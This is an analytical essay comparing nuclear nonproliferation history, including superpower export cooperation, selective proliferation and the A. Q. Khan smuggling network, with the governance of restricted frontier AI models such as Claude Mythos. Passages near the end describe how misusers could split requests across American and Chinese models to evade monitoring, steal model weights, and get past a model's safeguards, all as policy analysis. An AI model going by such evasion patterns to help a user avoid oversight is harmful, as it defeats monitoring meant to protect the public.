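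South Africa still went on to build half a dozen nuclear weapons in secret, which it later dismantled. The historian Hal Brands, in the same set of reviews as Nuti, thinks American pressure helped to keep it from openly revealing its arsenal before then. Stopping the test probably kept other governments from gaining a reason to build their own bombs, but the joint pressure led a determined state to hide its weapons rather than give them up. That pressure also depended on shafts that a satellite could photograph, whereas copying an AI model's weights leaves nothing a satellite could photograph.

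### Suppliers

The superpowers' cooperation became more regular after India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in May 1974. Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, explains that countries able to build reactors and make nuclear fuel had competed hard for customers since the 1950s, and that this open market had played a key role in India's programme. A supplier that refused a doubtful sale lost the contract, and the buyer could buy elsewhere.

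The main suppliers therefore began meeting in London to agree on export rules that all of them would apply to buyers elsewhere. This London Suppliers Group grew into today's Nuclear Suppliers Group. Rivals with nearly equal AI models face the same difficulty.

In the London meetings, the Soviet Union regularly argued for strict rules. Bidgood and Potter find that it sided with the United States more often than France, West Germany and Japan did, although all three were American allies. India's test had shaken American officials, much as China's use of Soviet help to build its bomb had shaken Soviet leaders. France and West Germany were trying to sell reactors, and strict rules would have cost them business. Commercial interests hindered agreement on exports more than political enmity did.

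The treaty held up better after India's test than many expected. O'Mahoney (2020) notes that several significant countries ratified it in the following two years, even though the test had cast doubt on whether it could work.

Senior American and Soviet officials also met privately every six months through much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies to discuss proliferation. The meetings continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation between the two governments broke down.

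The habit of working together seems to have helped. In *End of an Era* (2021), Bidgood and Potter argue that cooperation on proliferation leads to more cooperation, partly because negotiators who meet often come to know and trust one another. When they wrote, American and Russian officials had held few such meetings in four years, and the United States had left several agreements. They warn that shared interests alone do not guarantee cooperation. However, they chose only successful cases, to help revive cooperation, so their studies cannot show how often the same habits failed.

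### Did it take exactly two superpowers?

Coe and Vaynman built their model for a world with two superpowers. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, asks whether a rising power such as China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The model cannot be used to answer that question.

This kind of cooperation may be harder among three powers than between two. Two powers each have to trust only one rival not to befriend the countries they punish, but if there is a third, a country under pressure from two of them can turn to the other. China was that third power during the Cold War. It rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a tool of American and Soviet domination, and before joining in 1992 it helped Pakistan develop nuclear weapons.

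The United States, Russia and China worked together for a while. They supported UN sanctions against North Korea's nuclear programme, and all three were party to the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's. Petrovics (2026), in the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, traces the decline in cooperation from 2018, when the United States abandoned the Iran agreement, through Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia now depends on weapons from Iran and North Korea and opposes pressure on either. China has more than doubled its purchases of Iranian oil since 2020 and calls for relief from the sanctions on North Korea. Having three powers made it easier for cooperation to break down, but the immediate causes were the war in Ukraine and the US withdrawal from the Iran agreement.

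Petrovics argues that the United States, Russia and China would all still gain from reviving cooperation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, including these three, and if the system collapses, Russia and China could find themselves surrounded by American allies with their own bombs. That may be right in the long run, but the problem Coe and Vaynman identify remains, because each power does best when the others do the enforcing. Russia receives weapons from Iran and North Korea now, while the damage to the treaty comes later and falls on everyone.

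AI looks like the Cold War in that two countries are far ahead of the rest. But the United States and China have much less control over third states than the superpowers had over their blocs, and even the Soviet Union could not make Romania endorse a draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, the first time the three countries' leaders had met as a group. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi Jinping also called on the three to uphold the NPT. The promise is one sentence in a short declaration that also covers oil supplies and the International Criminal Court. The three leaders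 set no date for the talks and did not mention Iran or North Korea.

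## When have great powers given dangerous technology to their friends?

Great powers often give allies or clients a dangerous technology, or tolerate their getting it, while denying it to others. This is called selective proliferation. Nearly every nuclear-armed country had substantial help from a more advanced one, according to *Exporting the Bomb*, a Belfer Center notice for a Harvard seminar.

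Governments give dangerous technology to their friends for several reasons. They may want to create trouble for a rival or keep a client that might otherwise leave. Some need money. Others are competing with a rival for followers and fear that it will make the offer first. The motive matters for any joint policy, because a rival can pay a supplier to stop if the supplier only wants money, but has little to offer one that wants to weaken it.

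### Who exports nuclear technology

Matthew Kroenig (2010) argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states more than weak ones, where a strong state is one that could invade the country acquiring them. Once that country has the bomb, the strong state can no longer easily invade it or threaten to. The strong state may also be drawn into crises in the region, and its promises to protect other countries lose some of their value. A state too weak to invade that country has none of these losses, and may even gain if the new bomb constrains a stronger enemy. Kroenig calls the common view that poor countries sell nuclear technology because they need the cash essentially incorrect.

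Kroenig concludes that a state is most likely to export nuclear technology when it is weak relative to the buyer, shares an enemy with the buyer, and does not depend on a superpower that would punish it. His 2009 article tested these ideas on a data set of sensitive nuclear transfers. He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, and he found no support for economic explanations. Such transfers are rare, so the statistics rest on few cases.

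Competition for followers explains more about the sharing of civilian nuclear technology than about help with weapons, though civilian technology can also bring a country closer to a bomb. Brown University's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* summarises a 2019 article on the 1950s by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller. They argue that Soviet propaganda shamed the United States into its Atoms for Peace programme, which offered nuclear technology to clients and possible new friends. The Soviet Union then tried to outbid the Americans with its own programme. Finally, the two countries founded the IAEA together, because sharing the technology had begun to threaten their dominance over their own followers.

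The inspections came too late for some of the shared technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water.

### Five exceptions

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a bomb and promised it a sample weapon. Kroenig dates the sensitive transfers to 1958–60. The Soviet government decided in 1959 not to send the sample, and in 1960 it called its advisers home. By then China had trained scientists and a partly built uranium enrichment plant, and it tested a bomb in 1964. The case fits Kroenig's argument badly, because the Soviet Union shared a long border with China and could have invaded it. Soviet leaders seem to have put the alliance first and seen the danger afterwards. They ended up with a hostile nuclear neighbour, and their fear of it later helped to bring them to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

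**France and Israel.** France gave Israel sensitive nuclear help from 1959 to 1965. Both governments saw Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt as an enemy, and Egypt was aiding the rebels France was fighting in Algeria. The Kennedy administration tried to talk Israel out of building a bomb, but France was building its own arsenal and had little to fear from American displeasure. By 1967, Kroenig writes, Israel had probably built its first weapon. Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Arab governments have complained about this ever since. The treaty's 2015 review conference ended without agreement because of a dispute over making the Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

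**China and Pakistan.** In the 1980s China helped Pakistan, with which it shared an enemy in India. American officials concluded that the help included a bomb design. China had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no promise. The network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan later sold the design to Libya.

**The United States and Pakistan.** Washington cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment programme. That December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for supplying the Afghan resistance. Brands recalls in the reviews introduced by Maddux that Harold Brown, President Carter's Defense Secretary, said Washington still objected to the nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Generous aid followed under President Reagan. From 1985, American law allowed most of this aid only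 if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, the year after the Soviet army left Afghanistan.

Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work those reviews discuss, argue that Washington never really dropped its objection to Pakistan, Israel and South Africa building nuclear weapons. It could not stop them, so it pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and untested. Brands wonders whether they overstate this for Pakistan, and Brown's remark offers some support for his doubt. Pakistan did hold off from testing until 1998, after India tested that year. But Khan's sales abroad began during the years of American tolerance.

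**The United States and India.** The Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons sites closed to inspectors. The United States wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and American companies hoped for contracts. China soon agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan. China said an older agreement covered the reactors, but American officials said they needed an exemption like India's. The group kept its rule, but the rule did not stop either power from agreeing to nuclear trade with its friend.

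The Soviet Union helped China develop nuclear weapons, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan's nuclear technology went to Iran, Libya and North Korea. None of the suppliers could control what the recipient did next. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* finds that sensitive transfers are an important cause of nuclear proliferation, so exceptions for friends have probably contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

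### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

A company made the first comparable decision about an AI model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was better than almost any human at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead it gave chosen defenders access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay.

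Anthropic included no Chinese institution, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The announcement named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of cyberattacks, and justified the project partly by the need for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

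Most allies had to wait, however. Britain's AISI tested the model, but The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that of eight European cybersecurity agencies Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed talking to Anthropic about it. French ministers demanded access for European banks and companies, and the European Commission sent officials to San Francisco. Anthropic wanted to add several dozen organisations, but the White House refused on security grounds, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. From August 2026 the Commission's AI Office would also have the legal power to demand access to such models to assess their risks, the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) noted in May.

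On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says most were providers of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare, and first had to meet its security requirements. The post does not name the countries, but The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO had joined. But eleven days after the announcement, The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* said that Anthropic was still discussing the model with a handful of Indian organisations and had not yet shared it.

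### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

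This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, points out that the order stretched the law far. One rule it relied on concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every foreign person in the world. The Commerce Department had also long held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

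The reason for the order is still disputed. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, which may have prompted it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, but if its tests were right, the order denied foreigners help they could get from a Chinese company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

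European officials objected that the order treated allies like adversaries. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give the government more early access to its most capable models and to warn it promptly of serious ways around their safeguards.

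Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government on access for foreign partners. In mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander still described Mythos 5 as limited to approved American users. The EU got access in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

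### Taking it back

A country cannot take back a bomb design it has shared. When the Soviet advisers left, China kept what they had taught it. Mythos is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and customers only send it requests. Anthropic could therefore cut off every user at once. It can also watch for misuse, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to do so. A great power that lets an ally use a hosted model takes a smaller risk than Moscow took in 1958, and it keeps more influence over the ally.

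Some of what the ally gains is permanent, though. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. A partner that kept one secret instead of reporting it could use it in an attack long after losing access to the model. A client can also train its own model on the supplied model's answers, a technique known as distillation. And if an allied government insists on running the model on its own machines, it needs the weights, which are as hard to recall as a bomb design. The supplier's lead may also be short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

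The power to withdraw a model also gives clients a reason not to rely on it. According to Good Authority's summary of Kroenig's work, a superpower's protection makes countries less likely to want nuclear technology or to export it, but the end of an alliance can reverse this. Dependable access to American models might similarly persuade allies not to build their own. After the June order, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said that American models could be "shut off at any time" and that Europe needed its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts, backed by investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Röttger is probably right about the next few years, because European developers have fallen so far behind. Countries that cannot build a model can still turn to a Chinese one, and Beijing could outbid Washington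 for them, much as the superpowers outbid each other in the 1950s.

The analogy is weakest on harm to the rival. An Israeli or Pakistani bomb protected nobody else, whereas fixing a flaw that Mythos finds in the Linux operating system makes Chinese computers safer too. But Mythos can also find flaws to attack, and Chinese officials cannot check that an American ally uses it only for defence. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda of the US-China AI dialogue, because the idea is politically impossible in Washington. Any joint rule against supplying third states would then start with an exception for America's friends. Beijing would have to accept that exception or claim one of its own, as it did for Pakistan after 2008.

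## How did a Pakistani network sell nuclear technology despite export controls?

In 1975, while the main nuclear exporters were meeting in London to agree on supplier controls, a Dutch laboratory was losing some of the technology those controls would most need to protect. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked at the laboratory, FDO, which was a contractor for Urenco, the company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded to enrich uranium. Urenco used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall and the lighter ones, which sustain a chain reaction, stay nearer the middle. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or, by enriching the gas further, material for a bomb.

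Frits Veerman, a technician who worked with Khan, saw sensitive material at Khan's home and noticed that Khan kept asking for more information. Veerman warned of espionage, but nobody listened, and he lost his job. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority recognised what he had done only in 2020.

Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 and was soon running Pakistan's secret enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The Washington Post reported in 1979 that he had left with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant" (Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). The lists probably mattered as much as the blueprints, because Khan could use them to find European companies able to make the parts that Pakistan could not.

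### From buyer to seller

Khan built a network of middlemen and suppliers to equip Kahuta, and in the 1980s he began using the network to sell as well as buy. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), list his motives as money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. Some of his suppliers shared this hostility. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Peter Griffin, a British businessman who supplied Pakistan for years, told the journalist Steve Coll that "if everybody's got a big stick that's more security for the world".

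Iran became the network's first major customer in 1987. In the mid-1990s it also received about 500 centrifuges, some retired from Pakistan's own programme. Much of the public information about these deals comes from Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who first sold air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. According to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Tahir told investigators that he shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran for about $3 million, paid in cash. The 500 machines could have produced only about a quarter of the enriched uranium needed for one bomb each year, but Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have developed centrifuges at all without the network.

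North Korea probably received designs, a few sample centrifuges and a list of suppliers. Khan also made an offer to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected an American sting and asked for a sample first.

Libya ordered more from the network than any other customer. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan first made Libya an offer in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official decided that the technology was too difficult for his country. Libya returned to the network in 1995 and received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997. After September 2000 it ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model, then doubled the order. Around the end of 2001 the network also sent Libya instructions for designing and making a nuclear weapon.

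Albright and Hinderstein calculate that 10,000 centrifuges could have enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs a year, and think Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years. That timeline seems optimistic, because the network never delivered the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make, and a South African company that tried to make rotors had failed. The IAEA also concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components of a weapon.

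### Parts that nobody recognised

A centrifuge has about a hundred different components, so Libya's order came to roughly a million parts. Export rules were strictest for complete machines and for parts with no other use, so Khan's associates divided the work among small workshops in several countries and bought ordinary metals and machine tools to supply them. The IAEA traced the Libyan equipment to companies and middlemen in 13 countries, including Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and Switzerland.

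One of the workshops was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff. In 2001 Tahir offered it an order worth about 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million) for what he said were oil and gas parts. He sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to supervise. Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished, supposedly to protect trade secrets, and erased the drawings from the factory's computer. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, in grades that did not need an export licence.

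SCOPE made 14 types of component, none of which rotated. Malaysia's nuclear regulators later saw photographs of the parts and said they could not tell what they were for without seeing much more of the machine. The police concluded that SCOPE had been deceived and had broken no law. The police had reason to be lenient, because the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company, but Albright and Hinderstein also describe the owners as apparently unaware.

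SCOPE shipped the parts to a trading company in Dubai. The network's workshops usually sent goods there under a false end-user certificate, a document stating who will use an export and for what. Associates there then repacked the goods for Libya. The city's free zone had few meaningful controls, and most of the equipment later found in Libya had passed through it. Precision tools could take a similar route. According to Japanese press reports cited in Malaysiakini's *Japan's nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*, SCOPE bought a Japanese measuring instrument in late 2001, and IAEA inspectors found it in a Libyan nuclear laboratory about two years later.

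Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. South Africa and Turkey were members but enforced the group's rules poorly. Their membership helped the smugglers, because other members sent goods to companies there with almost no checks on how the buyers would use them. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies from imported European parts, and a South African company built the equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges.

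### Why governments waited

Western governments had plenty of warning but did little in response. By the early 1990s their intelligence agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, and in the mid-1990s IAEA inspectors in Iraq discovered Khan's offer. The United States had tolerated Pakistan's own bomb programme while it needed a supply route through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance, and Albright and Hinderstein write that in the 1990s it still too often put other priorities ahead of stopping Khan. After September 2001 it wanted Pakistan's help against Al Qaeda.

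The agencies also had a practical reason to wait. By 2000 American intelligence had penetrated part of the network, and seizing one shipment would have alerted the rest of it. When news of a seizure did come out, some members apparently destroyed evidence. But while the agencies watched between 2000 and 2003, Libya received uranium gas, the weapon documents and its first large deliveries of parts for the advanced centrifuge.

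### The BBC China and after

On 4 October 2003 Italian authorities in the port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and found five containers bound for Libya. The containers held 25,000 centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, according to the Taipei Times (2008). The searchers missed Turkish-made parts on the same ship, which went on to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its secret nuclear programme, and in 2004 Britain and the United States removed what remained of it.

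Pakistan's government was reluctant to arrest Khan, whom most Pakistanis considered a national hero. US Secretary of State Colin Powell later recalled telling President Pervez Musharraf that Washington was about to go public about Khan. In February 2004 Khan apologised on national television and took full responsibility (The Dispatch, 2021). He admitted selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. He received a conditional pardon and spent five years under house arrest, until a Pakistani court freed him in 2009.

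Most of Khan's associates were punished no more severely than he was. By 2005, Pakistan had detained many people but prosecuted none. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without trial, then released him in 2008 without saying whether investigators had found him innocent. Prosecutors in ten countries opened cases, but some did not know what investigators abroad had learned about citizens of the prosecutors' own countries. According to the Independent Institute's summary of a 2007 study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, some of Khan's associates had apparently escaped attention and could go back into business.

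### Did the Pakistani state know?

Khan maintained that no Pakistani government had known what he was doing, but many experts suspected he said this to spare the state embarrassment. According to Tahir, Khan told him that centrifuges and uranium gas had gone from Pakistan to Libya by air. It is hard to see how they left the country unless some official consented to the shipments or failed to ask basic questions about them. Successive governments denied that Khan was exporting anything, blocked investigations and refused to let outsiders question him.

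Other evidence suggests the network was a private business. Customers delivered cash to a flat that Khan used in Dubai, and he had most of the work for Libya done outside Pakistan. The weapon documents included handwritten notes, apparently by his staff, that mocked a rival Pakistani nuclear organisation. None of this shows that a government ordered the sales, but officials probably tolerated at least some of them. The state's role may have differed by customer, and the dealings with North Korea are the least understood.

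The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, said the case was alarming whether or not Pakistan's leaders knew about the network. If they knew, they could not be trusted with nuclear weapons. If they did not, the suppliers, material, enrichment technology and warhead designs had all been outside any state's control for the first time.

### Two repairs

President George W. Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, four months before the search at Taranto. Its members coordinate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. The initiative has no central organisation or dedicated budget, so it depends on each government's interest. It also depends on good intelligence, as the missed Turkish parts showed. Russia joined in 2004, but China stayed out because it doubted the legality of some interceptions.

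All the great powers voted for the second measure, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, in April 2004. It bars states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also make such trafficking a crime, secure sensitive materials and maintain export controls. Unlike the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, these duties bind every UN member. The resolution would cover a dealer like Khan if he was acting privately, but it does not prohibit one government from supplying another. Albright and Hinderstein expected resentment in the developing world because the Council had imposed these duties without negotiating a treaty.

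Most states have complied on paper with Resolution 1540. By August 2025, 185 had submitted a first report on their measures and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). But only two had sent additional information in the previous 17 months or so. The reports describe governments' laws but don't show whether customs officers could recognise a centrifuge part, and the network operated in South Africa and Turkey even though both had export rules. Malaysia passed a law on strategic exports in 2010. More than two decades after the resolution, only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have such laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office.

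The great powers disagree about how the UN should help other states. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), the United States wants to give the committee's experts more freedom, while Russia insists that the committee direct them strictly. In March 2026, the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts. At that month's Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the resolution and named AI among the technologies that could be misused for proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). He also objected to governments using nonproliferation as a pretext for export controls, which is China's usual complaint about American chip restrictions.

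### What carries over to AI

If Washington and Beijing brought other countries into an agreement on dangerous AI capabilities, members would probably relax their checks on one another, as the nuclear suppliers did. A lax member could then do more damage than an outsider, because buyers in the outsider's country would still face scrutiny. People who want to misuse AI already have reason to look for the least restricted system in any country, a practice called safety arbitrage. They could also use an address in a lax member country to buy other members' systems, much as chip smugglers use front companies in third countries.

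Someone misusing AI could split up the work as Khan did, putting one harmless-looking question to an American model and the next to a Chinese one, so that neither company would see the whole project. The companies could catch this only by comparing records. In 2005 the nuclear suppliers told one another which exports they had refused but not which they had approved, so even governments that were mostly friendly could not work out what a buyer was collecting. American and Chinese companies would have commercial and legal reasons to share even less.

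Stopping a trained insider may be even harder. Khan needed a government's money and years of buying abroad before he could use what he took from the Netherlands. The IAEA was disturbed to find that much of his network's information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form. Yet Libya had the drawings and never completed a working group of centrifuges. An employee who copied a frontier model's weights would be taking a finished product, which the buyer could run as soon as it had enough chips.

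Khan's confirmed customers were all governments, though members of his network were also suspected of helping Al Qaeda. A terrorist group could hardly have built and run a centrifuge plant, but it could run a stolen AI model on rented computers.

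## What did the United States and Russia achieve together against nuclear terrorism?

Libya bought drawings and parts from Khan but never made any bomb material. After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, a thief or a hostile government had a chance to get the material without making it. Four new states, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan held the third- and fourth-largest arsenals in the world. There were also large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, either of which can fuel a bomb. Harrell and Hoffman's *Plutonium Mountain* (2013) describes security at Russian nuclear sites as often woeful. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the few remaining Russian soldiers had no ammunition or fuel, and the Russian director of the town there lost his job in 1993 on charges of selling its equipment.

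Even a terrorist group might have bought or stolen the enriched uranium that a centrifuge plant produces. Al Qaeda tried to get a nuclear bomb and carried out crude explosive tests in the Afghan desert before September 2001.

### Paying a rival to disarm

In 1991 the US Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. It set up what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, under which American money, equipment and contractors helped the former Soviet states dismantle or secure their weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all their warheads, and Kazakhstan's last ones went to Russia in 1995. In 1994 American aircraft flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan.

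The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the totals up to May 2013, a month before a narrower agreement replaced the one that had let the Pentagon work in Russia:

| | Around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
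| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes | 194 | 194 | 194 |

These figures are impressive, but most of them concern arms reduction, including cuts to weapons such as missile submarines that terrorists would not have used. The most important work against nuclear terrorism was less visible. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Pentagon's programme improved security at 24 warhead storage sites, and the US Energy Department helped to protect warheads in storage and bomb material at civilian, naval and weapons sites. The department also helped Russia to shut down the reactors that made plutonium for its weapons.

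The United States paid for most of this. The Boston Globe put American spending on protecting Russian bomb material at about $2 billion, according to DefenceTalk. From 1992 the United States, Japan and European countries also paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their knowledge. In 2002 six other rich democracies agreed to share more of the cost. Under the plan, known as "10 plus 10 over 10", the United States would provide $10 billion and the other six would together provide another $10 billion over ten years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *10 Plus 10 Over 10 Program*.

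In return, American experts got into places that their intelligence services had spent decades trying to see. They eventually worked at all but a few of the Russian sites that held nuclear weapons or bomb material. But arguments over access delayed some of the work by months or years, and Russia never let the Americans improve security at the plants where it assembles and takes apart warheads. The United States paid most of the cost of a huge storage building at Mayak, in the Urals, but never learned how Russia was using it.

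Russia contributed expertise, and in the 1990s its specialists found a fault in American software for tracking nuclear material that could make some of the material disappear from the records, according to Matthew Bunn of Harvard in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*.

### The plutonium at Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. A full nuclear explosion mixes the leftover plutonium with tons of rock, which makes it very hard to recover. But scientists there also ran experiments with little or no nuclear explosion. In some, they crushed plutonium with ordinary explosives to check that a warhead would not go off in an accident. These experiments left usable plutonium in tunnels, shallow boreholes and large steel chambers. The scientists went home after 1991, and Moscow did not tell Kazakhstan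 what they had left behind.

People who had lost their jobs at the site began to strip it for scrap metal. The copper cables they pulled up ran towards where the experiments had taken place. The United States was paying to close the tunnels, but only to prevent further weapons tests there, and it could not send its own officials more than 50 metres inside. In 1995 scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, warned in a memo that another country could use the site as a plutonium mine, and they worried mainly about Iran.

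Little happened until April 1998, when Siegfried Hecker, who had recently retired as director of Los Alamos, visited the site. He found miles of trenches dug with heavy machinery and an unguarded gate. He estimated that the site might hold as much as 200 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least a dozen bombs. That July he took his photographs to Russia's two weapons laboratories, whose scientists he had been visiting since 1992. Radi Ilkaev, who ran the older laboratory, told him that Russia never wanted to go back, because Kazakhstan might demand an expensive clean-up. Hecker then showed him the photographs of the trenches, and the next morning Ilkaev introduced him to two men who had worked at the site. At the other laboratory a senior scientist, Evgeny Avrorin, was more suspicious and said it sounded like intelligence to him.

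In 1999 Hecker, Ilkaev and the Kazakh scientist Kairat Kadyrzhanov signed an agreement during a conference in Almaty. The United States would pay, Russia would supply the information, and Kazakhstan would do the fieldwork.

The Americans needed to confirm that a hole contained plutonium. The instrument that detects it, a spectrometer, can also measure its mix of isotopes, which are variants of the element with different atomic weights. Russia kept the mix in its warheads secret, so scientists from the two countries agreed that the Americans could look at the display just long enough to see that plutonium was there. The Americans had to erase the readings at once and bury any samples.

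Russia revealed the locations gradually, as each job went well, starting with the boreholes, which Kazakh crews covered with a concrete dome. In 2003 it identified three steel chambers in a bunker as a trial. When the Americans did not use the work for spying, it identified three more inside Degelen Mountain, where most of the tunnels were. It disclosed the rest in April 2005, nearly seven years after Hecker's visit to Ilkaev. The mountain still held about 100 kilograms of recoverable plutonium, along with weapon components from which a thief could have learned to build a fairly sophisticated bomb. Even then the Russians gave the 16 sites code names and ranked them by danger. They later agreed to take back two of the three most sensitive items and sealed the third in concrete.

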